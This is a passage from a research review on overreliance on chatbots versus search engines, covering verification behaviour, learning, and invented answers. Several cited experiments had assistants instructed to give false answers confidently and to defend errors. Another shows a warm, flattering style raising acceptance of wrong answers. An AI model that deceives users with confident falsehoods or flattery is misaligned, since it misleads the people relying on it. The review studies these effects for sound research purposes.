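The result depends heavily on six workers who completed all five sets of questions and so supplied 60% of the comparisons. The worse replies were also not necessarily false, so preferring one was not always a mistake.

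In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated less when the wording reflected the model's uncertainty.

Confident wording is harder to assess. In the survey *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), several students warned that a model's confidence and apparent clarity could mislead users. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study, however, thought the AI was more confident in its true replies than in its false ones. The wording may have given them a useful clue, or they may have assumed the AI was confident whenever they believed the reply.

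Nearly a quarter of the students' 87 comments about hallucination concerned incorrect or non-existent sources. A made-up source is one of the easier hallucinations to discover, because a student who looks for it won't find it. But students can only report the errors they noticed, so the survey cannot measure how many they missed.

### Accuracy can fall without confidence falling

In most of these experiments, people rated replies that someone else had prepared. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) let people question an assistant themselves in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They asked 917 people in the United States and Britain to answer nine questions about news and history videos, in three rounds of three. One group had only the videos. The other groups could use the videos, an assistant that had processed them, or both.

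For some participants, the assistant began giving wrong answers in the third round. Møller and colleagues had instructed it to mix false claims with real details from the videos, including timestamps, and never to express doubt. Between 8% and 10% of its replies were still correct.

The table shows, in percentage points, how each version of the assistant changed the share of questions participants answered correctly, compared with people who had only the videos.

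| Did the participant watch the part containing the answer? | Helpful assistant | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +3 to +7 | −5 to −9 |
| No | +27 to +35 | −29 to −32 |

Participants who had the misleading assistant and had not watched the relevant part got about 20% of the questions right. They would have scored about 10% if they had all copied the assistant, so most of them probably accepted what it told them. Participants chose what to watch, so those who skipped the relevant part may have differed in other ways from those who watched it. The sizes of the effects in the table are therefore less certain than the overall pattern.

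Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The average was around 4.5 whether they had a helpful assistant, a misleading one or none, so people who were wrong four times out of five were nearly as confident as people who were usually right. Confidence was slightly lower among people who had not watched the relevant part.

A few participants became suspicious. In the third round, people given the misleading assistant were more likely to ask it a question and then watch the relevant part of the video before answering. They did this for 15.7% of answers about short videos, compared with 7.9% with the helpful assistant, and for 13.8% of answers about longer videos, compared with 9.9%. Participants with short videos also lost the time advantage that the helpful assistant had given them, perhaps because some were checking the misleading assistant's claims.

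This assistant was more deceptive than an ordinary chatbot because it was wrong about 90% of the time and was instructed to sound certain. It had also given mostly correct answers in two earlier rounds, which probably encouraged people to trust it. Everyday use of an ordinary chatbot can have the same effect. But every question in the experiment was answered in a video lasting at most a few minutes. The saver has no such video and would have to find the regulator's register before checking anything.

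These results mostly support the first prediction for obscure questions, although some users noticed errors in each of the larger experiments. They do not show that chatbots are worse than search engines in this respect, because there was no comparison group of people using search engines. Such a group could have done just as badly, since Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online also became more likely to believe false news.

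### Whether familiarity helps

The fourth prediction was that people unfamiliar with a topic would accept more invented answers than experts. Łajewska and colleagues also expected familiarity to matter, and it did affect how correct workers thought the replies were. But there was no sign that workers who knew more about a topic were better at detecting the planted errors (p = 0.96 for the interaction between familiarity and the presence of an error in the correctness ratings).

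This is weak evidence against the prediction. Workers rated their own familiarity, and most said they knew little about most of the topics, so there were few knowledgeable people to compare with the rest. But the result agrees with *The Decision to Verify* (2026), in which greater familiarity went with lower accuracy when a chatbot was wrong.

Familiarity may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in Møller and colleagues' study were more confident about the Olympics and the Titan submersible disaster than about the 2025 Louvre robbery. The researchers suggest that heavier media coverage had made the first two topics more familiar. Participants were also more accurate about the Olympics, but the researchers report no similar gain in accuracy for the Titan disaster.

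Users tend to think that knowing a subject helps them judge a chatbot's answers about it. In interviews for *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), two participants said ChatGPT's replies were difficult to verify on subjects outside their expertise. One of Łajewska and Balog's workers trusted a reply because they already knew it was correct, while another had no previous knowledge and saw no real difference between two replies. Neither study measured whether people with more knowledge caught more errors.

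Both views could be right if specific knowledge helps and general familiarity does not. Someone who knows which grapes grow in Penedès can reject the false Malbec recommendation immediately, while someone who drinks a lot of Spanish wine may recognise the name Penedès and find the recommendation more convincing. An experienced investor may also trust the chatbot's answer more because they recognise the large firm it names. Knowing that regulators keep a register of authorised funds would be more useful, but none of these experiments measured whether people knew how to check an answer.

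## Whether users check answers and when they stop looking

The second prediction was that lay users would stop at the first satisfying answer, sooner or with weaker evidence than people who use search engines. Researchers mostly measure this by counting queries, clicks and visits to other websites. A low count can be harmless, because someone who stops after one correct answer saves time without losing anything.

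### Fewer searches and fewer clicks

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from spring 2023 in which people were randomly assigned either a conventional search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Participants imagined running a delivery service in a city and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants could make up to ten searches for each choice.

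Comparing two vehicles this way requires the cargo space and length of each. People using a search engine often look up one figure for one vehicle at a time, while people using a language model can ask for the whole comparison in a single prompt. Participants using the language model finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries, and enjoyed the experience more. When the model was right, their choices were about as accurate as those of the search engine group.

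The last choice was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task specified cargo space with the rear seats folded, but the model tended to report the 4Runner's space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. Participants over-relied on the wrong figures. This fits the prediction well, since asking less saved time on the earlier choices but caused mistakes on this one. However, Spatharioti and colleagues chose the 4Runner because they knew the model got it wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

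Stopping sooner did no measurable harm in a larger experiment, described in NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*. In it, 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks, and they could also visit other websites. According to *The Decision to Verify*, which summarises the results, the ChatGPT group visited fewer other websites and did no worse at the task.

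The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* describes an early experiment with a very small sample. ChatGPT users scored 5.83 on average when fact-checking a news story, compared with 8.37 for Google users. ChatGPT was wrong when people asked it whether a statement was true, but right when they asked specifically about the accuracy of the information. Asking again with different wording would have helped, yet the researchers judged that 70.8% of the ChatGPT group relied too much on its replies.

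The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Google's AI summaries, which appear above the ordinary results. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, and 18% produced a summary.

| What people did after seeing the results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
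|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked on an AI summary's sources in only about 1% of visits, and on ordinary results about half as often as when there was no summary. They usually didn't click on a result with or without a summary, so AI doesn't explain most of the failure to read further.

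The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "when", but for 8% of searches of one or two words, and questions may need fewer clicks than other searches. Pew Research Center also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page from the one Pew recorded. The data do not show whether the summaries were right, so we cannot tell whether people were wrong to stop looking.

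### Some people always check and others never do

*The Decision to Verify* (May 2026) is the most detailed experiment on who checks a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, with links to sources. The chatbot's answer was right for three randomly chosen questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

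Most participants behaved the same way on all six questions, with 82 people visiting at least one page that had nothing to do with AI each time and 63 never visiting one. Another 54 visited one for only some questions. But when the researchers asked afterwards how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong.

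Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. This suggests that an invented answer doesn't prompt people to look further, so whether the saver with the nonexistent fund discovers the invention would depend mainly on whether they check everything.

When people did check, they seldom used the chatbot's links, which accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. They preferred to run their own searches. This is a better test in one respect, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer may also cite sources that seem to support it.

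Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. For someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher, or just over one point on a seven-point scale, the odds of visiting a non-AI page (the chance of visiting one divided by the chance of not visiting one) were about fifteen times lower. But participants rated their trust at the end, after seeing the chatbot's mistakes. Low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust, because people who checked would have caught more of the mistakes.

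The experiment probably overstates how much people check trivial facts in everyday life. A correct answer earned a 10p bonus, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so even a perfect check was worth only about 5p on average. Yet participants visited more than two pages per question. They were also willing to install tracking software for a study, and they had a search button in front of them. The researchers excluded anyone who copied the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes, which probably removed some of the most reliant users. The saver, with £10,000 at stake, has a much better reason to check than any participant had.

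### What makes people agree

Half of the participants used a warm-style chatbot. It gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. The table shows how the warm style and other factors multiplied the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's answer. For trust, familiarity and difficulty, each figure is for a one-standard-deviation increase.

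| Factor | When the chatbot was wrong | When the chatbot was right |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | × 2.0 | × 1.7 |
| More familiarity with the topic | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Warm style | × 2.1 | × 1.9 (may be chance) |
| Question seemed harder for a chatbot | × 0.15 | × 0.21 |

Every factor affected acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction, and none made people better at telling the two apart. People who trusted chatbots accepted more answers of both kinds, while people who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot rejected more of both.

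Knowledge of AI seemed to help. People who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right. They didn't check more often than others, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

As in the earlier work on familiarity, few participants knew much about the topics. Average familiarity was about 2 out of 7 for every question.

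Participants may have rated a question as hard for the chatbot partly because they had already rejected its answer. They gave the rating after answering, so someone who had found a website that contradicted the chatbot would naturally say the question had been hard for it.

A warm style may make people more willing to accept any answer, whether right or wrong. The researchers conclude that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong, because only that effect was statistically significant. But the evidence for this difference is weak, since the effect is almost the same size when the chatbot is right (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 when it is wrong). Few participants seemed aware that warmth influenced them. Only seven mentioned it when explaining their decisions, and four of those said it put them off.

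### A question whose answer was "none"

One of the six questions, very close to the saver's, was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund focused on India in 2025. No firm had done so, so the correct option was "None". When the chatbot was wrong, it named BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager.

The researchers found this question on Search Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI systems that search the web. They had planned to take all six questions from there, choosing ones that both systems had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of those correctly. They wrote the other five themselves.

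The India question stayed hard because many web pages describe investments that nearly match it. Some firms had made such commitments in other years or for other amounts, and some had made several smaller investments. Someone checking the BlackRock answer would find pages that seemed to support it and would have to notice that the year or the amount was wrong. In contrast, a search for the Meridian fund finds nothing under that exact name.

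| Average response | The India fund question | The other five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for the chatbot (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 10) | 7.0 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Familiarity with the topic (1 to 7) | 1.7 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Visited at least one other page | 62% | 62% to 64% |
| Pages visited | 2.5 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

Participants thought this question was the hardest one for the chatbot, and they were least confident in their own answers to it. But they checked it no more than the others and agreed with the chatbot about as often. Their accuracy on it was low, though they did worst on a question about the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right.

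Participants could arrive at "none" much more easily than they would at home, because it was one of four listed options and so they knew there might be no such firm. About half of them also saw the chatbot choose it. The saver has no list and would have to think of the possibility without help. The low accuracy is therefore more worrying than it would be for an open question, but one question in one experiment is very little evidence.

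### Checking without finding out

In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who checked more non-AI pages did not get more questions right. The study's design partly explains this. When the chatbot was wrong, it gave the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search would often confirm the mistake. Participants also tended to accept one source that agreed with the chatbot as enough.

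Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, and the researchers suggest consulting them as a way to check answers. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several chatbots rather than from the consulting itself. The researchers also picked questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, so a second chatbot could repeat the first one's mistake.

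Checking was equally unhelpful in a small study of health questions. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), 22 people used a page with a search engine and a GPT-3.5 chatbot side by side. They answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain, while thinking aloud. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The chatbot gave no sources unless asked.

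| Tools used | Times used | Correct answers | Times the person considered where information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 26 | 77% | 16 |
| Chatbot only | 17 | 76% | 0 |
| Both | 45 | 47% | 27 |

Mayerhofer and colleagues saw an attempt at verification in only one of the 17 cases where people used only the chatbot. That person asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and ended up with the right answer. One participant noticed that the chatbot gave no source and said the answer could not be verified, but would still "trust 100%" what the chatbot said.

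This supports the prediction that chatbot users settle for weaker evidence, but they were right as often as people who used only the search engine. The low score for using both tools is misleading because people mostly used both on the two hardest questions. Across all 88 answers, the correlation between checking and being correct was only 0.03.

Looking for information made people's answers to those two questions less accurate. The share who answered the traction question correctly fell from 59%, mostly by guessing, to 14% afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7. People did badly whichever tool they used, so the chatbot was not the only cause.

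Some people check a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants used it to rank objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include errors, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if anyone objected.

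In the survival task, nine people who relied heavily on the chatbot shared a distinctive pattern of pausing for a long time, then typing and rewording a follow-up question. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", so some of them had noticed a real problem, but they still deferred to the chatbot. One reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

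People who relied on the chatbot less tended to start by reading the task carefully, and several formed their own idea of the answer before looking at a reply. When planning the trip, these users copied and pasted one to three times a minute and often edited what they had pasted. The most reliant users copied and pasted five or six times a minute and changed little.

These patterns suggest that some ways of working may lead to overreliance, but the study cannot show that they cause it. Liu and colleagues had a program group short stretches of activity, then interpreted the groups by hand. In the article and travel tasks, they measured reliance by how many planted errors ended up in people's work, so someone who wrote a short summary could score well without noticing any errors. Participants had only 15 minutes per task and had to use the chatbot, which discouraged them from looking elsewhere.

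Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks the researchers had already planned. Nine said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. This is a sensible way to save effort if they check later, but the sessions were too short to show whether they did.

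A successful check could also lead people to stop checking too soon. One researcher, who had seen inaccurate quotations before, looked one up in the original paper. The words were there, although the chatbot had joined parts of two sentences. The researcher then accepted the next two quotations without checking them. Similarly, someone could confirm that a large investment firm exists and stop there, without checking whether it launched the Meridian fund.

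### Turning to a chatbot when a search fails

Chatbots may also change what people do when an ordinary search finds nothing. In Mayerhofer and colleagues' study, eight of the 22 participants switched from the search engine to the chatbot because their searches were not working, twelve times in total. One said, "Honestly, I'm not finding anything", then typed the question into the chatbot. Participants also switched from the chatbot to the search engine, to check an answer. None switched because the chatbot had failed to reply, since it always gave them something that addressed the question.

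All four health questions had answers, so switching after a poor search was reasonable. When a question has no answer, the same habit leads people to discount the empty search, which is their best clue that no answer exists. If the saver's search for the exact name found nothing and a chatbot then named a firm, the empty search would look like the search engine's fault. Research on conventional search assumes that people who find nothing will eventually reword the query or give up. With a chatbot that always replies, they can instead accept the reply and feel they have succeeded.

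One of the academics had a similar experience with a chatbot that could not find relevant earlier work on a new research topic. The researcher asked for sources three times, but the chatbot kept repeating the same two partly relevant links and added made-up references in a convincing academic format. There may have been little to find, and knowing that would have been useful, since a researcher looking for a new topic wants one that nobody has studied yet.

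The academic looked for one of these references on the page the chatbot had linked to and in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic publications, and found it in neither. Others in the study looked up every reference this way because they had come across made-up ones before. People seem to learn to check the kinds of answer they have previously found to be wrong. A saver who has never caught a chatbot inventing a fund won't have learned from experience to check that a fund exists.

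### Rejecting right answers

Many people are wary of AI answers, sometimes too wary. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people look up health questions in 2024 with Google, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa. Participants often skipped Google's AI summaries and went to the ordinary results. Many doubted ChatGPT's accuracy but still used it to summarise a complicated subject or suggest search terms, as one step in a longer search.

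This is hard to reconcile with the click data, in which people who saw a summary usually read no further. The settings may explain the difference. Wardle and colleagues asked people to explain aloud whether they trusted what they saw, and many of the questions were about their own health. The click data cover every search people made in a month, including ones that hardly mattered to them.

In *The Decision to Verify*, 31 people said they distrusted chatbots by default, and 19 said they trusted them. This distrust helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. It was more reasonable in the experiment than it would be for most everyday questions, because half of the chatbot's answers were false.

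According to rough estimates from the experiment's statistical models, a typical participant with the neutral chatbot accepted about 35% of wrong answers and rejected about 25% of right ones. With the warm chatbot, the same person would have accepted about 53% of wrong answers and rejected about 15% of right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer did not always help, since participants could still choose another wrong option from the list.

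These figures suggest that the best level of suspicion depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Let *w* be the share of its answers that are wrong. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the warm one leads people to accept an extra 18% of wrong answers but to keep an extra 10% of right ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the warm chatbot does less harm overall when

0.10 × (1 − *w*) > 0.18 × *w*

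This holds when *w* is below about 36%. That threshold is very uncertain, because the effect of warmth on right answers may be due to chance, but the same reasoning applies to anything that makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's answers. Greater willingness would prevent more mistakes than it caused on questions that chatbots nearly always get right, such as the population of Tokyo. It can only do harm when the question is about something that does not exist, because every substantive answer is then wrong. The saver does not know which kind of question this is, and so cannot know in advance how suspicious to be.

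## What people learn from chatbots compared with searching

The third prediction was that people who get an immediate answer learn less than people who search. They could learn less about the fact they asked for, the surrounding topic, or the limits of what anyone knows, including that their question has no answer. The only fact for the saver to learn about the phantom fund is that it does not exist. Most experiments measure learning about the surrounding topic, and their results conflict.

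### The fact asked for

Chatbot users seem to find ordinary facts at least as well as people who search. *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet* describes a group task in 13 medical courses, in which each group used only one type of source. The ChatGPT groups scored 107 points for matching the sample solution, compared with 97 for the Google groups and 60 for the groups that read scientific papers. The ChatGPT and Google groups tied on extra correct information, with 262 pieces each. The scores measure what students could put together with their source, which may be more than they later remembered.

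Searching may make facts harder to remember. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo ran five experiments in which people studied for a quiz by either searching online or receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. Because both groups had the same information, this is a fairly direct test of whether searching itself helps people learn facts, and the results suggest it does not. The experiments did not involve chatbots, but a chatbot also gives people information without their having to search for it.

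### The shape of the topic

The largest set of experiments supports the prediction. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, learned about the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote their advice.

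Across the experiments, people who used AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. People who used web links wrote longer advice that varied more from person to person. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that the ChatGPT users were free to ask follow-up questions.

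In the second experiment, each of the 1,979 participants typed a single query and received the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. People who got the summary still seemed to learn less, most likely because people with links had to read several pages and combine them. Google users' advantage cannot be due to better information, since both groups received the same facts, or to rewording queries and following new leads, since nobody could search again. If combining the pages is the reason, putting an answer together teaches people something even when the search itself does not, which would also fit the quiz results.

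In a study reported by infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun mainly measured how much people thought they had learned and what advice they wrote, which are indirect signs of knowledge. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so some may have known more than they wrote. Samples of over a thousand people can reveal very small differences, so the consistent results show that the effect is reliable but not that it is large.

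Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, asked 91 students at a German university to find out whether a friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group used Google and the other used a version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5, both for exactly 20 minutes. The students then rated the mental load of the task and wrote a recommendation without notes. Two raters counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as the risk of inhaling particles from a spray.

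| Average | Google | ChatGPT | Variation explained by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load from irrelevant or badly presented information (1 to 7) | 3.96 | 3.00 | 9% |
| Load from the complexity of the material (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 3.16 | 15% |
| Load from making sense of the material (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 3.14 | 27% |
| Relevant points mentioned (0 to 7) | 1.87 | 1.20 | 11% |

The difference in relevant points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, although both groups mentioned few points. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the Google users learned more because they worked harder to make sense of the material. But they measured this work partly by asking how difficult it was to connect the main ideas, and a confused student would also find that difficult. The ChatGPT users may also have studied for less time, because they may have finished early and waited for the session to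 end.

### Eight days of learning about food

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked participants to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, then tested their knowledge. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used Google with its AI summaries turned off. Of the 40 people assigned to each group, only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users completed the study.

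On a final test scored out of 17, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86. The difference is about half a standard deviation, but it may be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.14.

The groups differed most on two multiple-choice questions. The share of ChatGPT users who correctly interpreted a nutrition label went from 64% before the study to 57% after it, while the share of Google users rose from 62% to 95%. One ChatGPT user wished the chatbot had provided a real label to practise on. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, 21% of ChatGPT users and 57% of Google users were right. But Mittal and colleagues tested nine such questions separately, and neither difference between the groups would remain statistically significant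 after a standard correction for that many tests.

Participants also kept diaries of how they looked for information. The table shows the share of entries that mentioned each behaviour.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Followed up on their own initiative | 37% | 28% |
| Chose information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
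| Checked against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Took away facts or general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Took away something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Finished satisfied | 88% | 89% |

ChatGPT users asked follow-up questions but rarely browsed. The saver may not know that a register of funds exists and so cannot ask about it, but could come across it while browsing. ChatGPT users finished satisfied about as often as Google users, so they apparently did not feel a need to browse.

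The diaries contain only what people chose to write down, and each person wrote several entries. Mittal and colleagues do not claim that the differences in behaviour caused the differences in test scores. Most of the ChatGPT group dropped out or were removed for poor diary entries, so those who remained may have been unusual.

### An experiment that found no difference

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 194 people to use a search engine or a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. Each participant researched one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear uniforms, and listed arguments on both sides before and after the research.

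Search engine users listed an average of 2.58 new arguments afterwards, and chatbot users 2.77. On a four-point scale for reasoning quality, search engine users scored 2.85 and chatbot users 2.82. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The results are also compatible with chatbot users learning up to about 0.4 fewer arguments or 0.8 more, so they do not rule out a modest disadvantage for chatbot users.

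The measure may also have missed some learning. Participants rarely repeated the arguments they had listed earlier, so Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues counted any argument a person had not listed before as new. People probably already knew some of these arguments but had not thought of them the first time. The topics were so familiar that there may have been little left to learn with either tool.

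Chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the task, while search engine users spent five and a half. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, by contrast, people who used AI summaries spent less time than those who used web links. Chatbot users may therefore learn as much as search engine users when they spend longer on a topic. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also used different topics, models and participants. If it is right, people learn less from chatbots partly because chatbots are faster to use.

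Browsing records also suggest that using chatbots doesn't necessarily narrow what people explore. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found patterns suggesting that people who use language models explore more of the web. But curious people may be more likely to use chatbots, so the chatbots may not be the cause.

### Learning to judge without help

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who get a chatbot's help judging news learn to judge it on their own. Their 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four headlines with images were real or fake, then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right verdict. Afterwards, they judged new items alone.

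Discussing news items with the chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this fall came from fake items. This is worrying for the saver, because recognising a phantom fund is more like recognising a fake news item than confirming a real one.

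On the items people judged at the start of each session, before any help, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.127). MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, reports a 15-point decline compared with before the study, which is misleading because both measurements behind that figure came just after people had used the chatbot.

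People therefore showed no sign of having learned to detect fake news, but it is unclear whether they lost a lasting skill. They may have done worse after using the chatbot because they had come to depend on it, or because they were tired or bored by that point in a 40-minute session. The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Rani and colleagues had also already removed the news items that their system got wrong, so participants had good reason to rely on it while it was available.

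### Search engines also make people overconfident

Search engines led people to overestimate their knowledge before chatbots did. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which people who searched online for explanations overestimated their own understanding, even on questions unrelated to what they had looked up. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated and extended this work in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching.

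In 2021, the psychologist Adrian Ward reported that people who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions expected to know more in future without the internet than people who had relied on their own memory.

According to the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect that Fisher, Goddu and Keil found occurred even when a search turned up nothing. A saver whose search failed might therefore feel more knowledgeable about investments without having learned anything. But the experiments measured how much people thought they knew, not whether they concluded that there was nothing to find.

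There is little sign that chatbots inflate this confidence more than search engines do. In the experiment by Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, chatbot users rated their learning at 3.85 out of 5 and search engine users rated theirs at 3.88, and the two groups were equally certain of their opinions. Melumad and Yun's participants reported learning fewer new things from AI summaries than from web links, so they seem to have been at least partly aware of the difference.

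### Chatbots as tutors

Chatbots can help people learn when teachers build them into a course. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025. In all four, using language models was generally associated with moderate to large gains in knowledge and achievement, and moderate gains in reasoning.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models, with 955 participants. The aids improved theoretical knowledge by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that the effect in a new trial could plausibly range from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

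Even if the average gain is real, it may not apply to lay searchers. Students in a course have a syllabus and teachers who know what they should learn, while the saver has one question and does not know what else to ask.

In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake news on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they tended to do slightly worse during the conversation. Danry told MIT News that systems that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign people to chatbots that asked more or fewer questions, so the questions may not have caused the improvement. They also examined many conversational strategies, so a few were likely to show a correlation by chance.

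### When there is nothing to learn but that

None of these studies tested whether people given a question with no answer learned that it had none. Stadler and colleagues came closest, because their topic, the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen, was scientifically unsettled. But of seven possible points, students earned one for mentioning that the risks were high or uncertain and another for mentioning that they were low or that there were no known risks, so a student who concluded only that nobody yet knew would have scored poorly. About one student in six in each group made no recommendation either way, so the ChatGPT users were apparently no more likely than the others to take a side.

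The evidence that people learn by putting an answer together themselves comes from well-covered topics such as gardening and nutrition. It may not apply to the phantom fund, where a searcher finds similar results but nothing about the fund itself. A chatbot that replies that there appears to be no such fund could teach the saver more than a failed search would, and in less time.

Whether this happens often enough depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of such questions on which the chatbot says that it can find no such thing, *b* the share of users who then conclude that the thing doesn't exist, and *r* the share of searchers who reach the same conclusion. If users who get an invented answer never reach it, chatbot users learn that there is no answer more often than searchers when

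*a* × *b* > *r*

In Jung and Gonen's tests with invented names, Gemini 3.6 Flash without web search abstained in 72% to 86% of its replies about dates and places. If 80% of users believed those abstentions, 58% to 69% would learn that the thing does not exist. With the on-device model that made up answers to 69% of questions with false premises, at most 31% would learn this, even if everyone believed its abstentions. No published experiment appears to have measured *b* or *r* for lay users, so nobody can say whether chatbot users or searchers learn more.

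A fair test would also have to include obscure things that do exist, or people who concluded that everything unfamiliar was invented would get a perfect score. It should record false beliefs too, because a searcher who fails to reach the right conclusion may still have doubts, while a chatbot user given an invented answer may have none.

Finally, participants should have to judge a second fund on their own, because someone who found the regulator's register while searching can use it again, whereas someone who believed the chatbot's answer has learned about only one fund.

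## Ways of showing users that an answer may not exist

The fifth prediction was that restoring signs that an answer may not exist reduces overreliance. The most direct test would be to give people questions about things that do not exist and add a line such as "a search for this exact name returned nothing" to some of the chatbot's answers. No published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have tested other signals, such as hedges, links and warnings, but almost always with questions that had correct answers. These experiments can show whether a signal leads people to reject a wrong answer, but not whether it leads them to conclude that no right answer exists.

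### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in 2023, half of which were wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half opened with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

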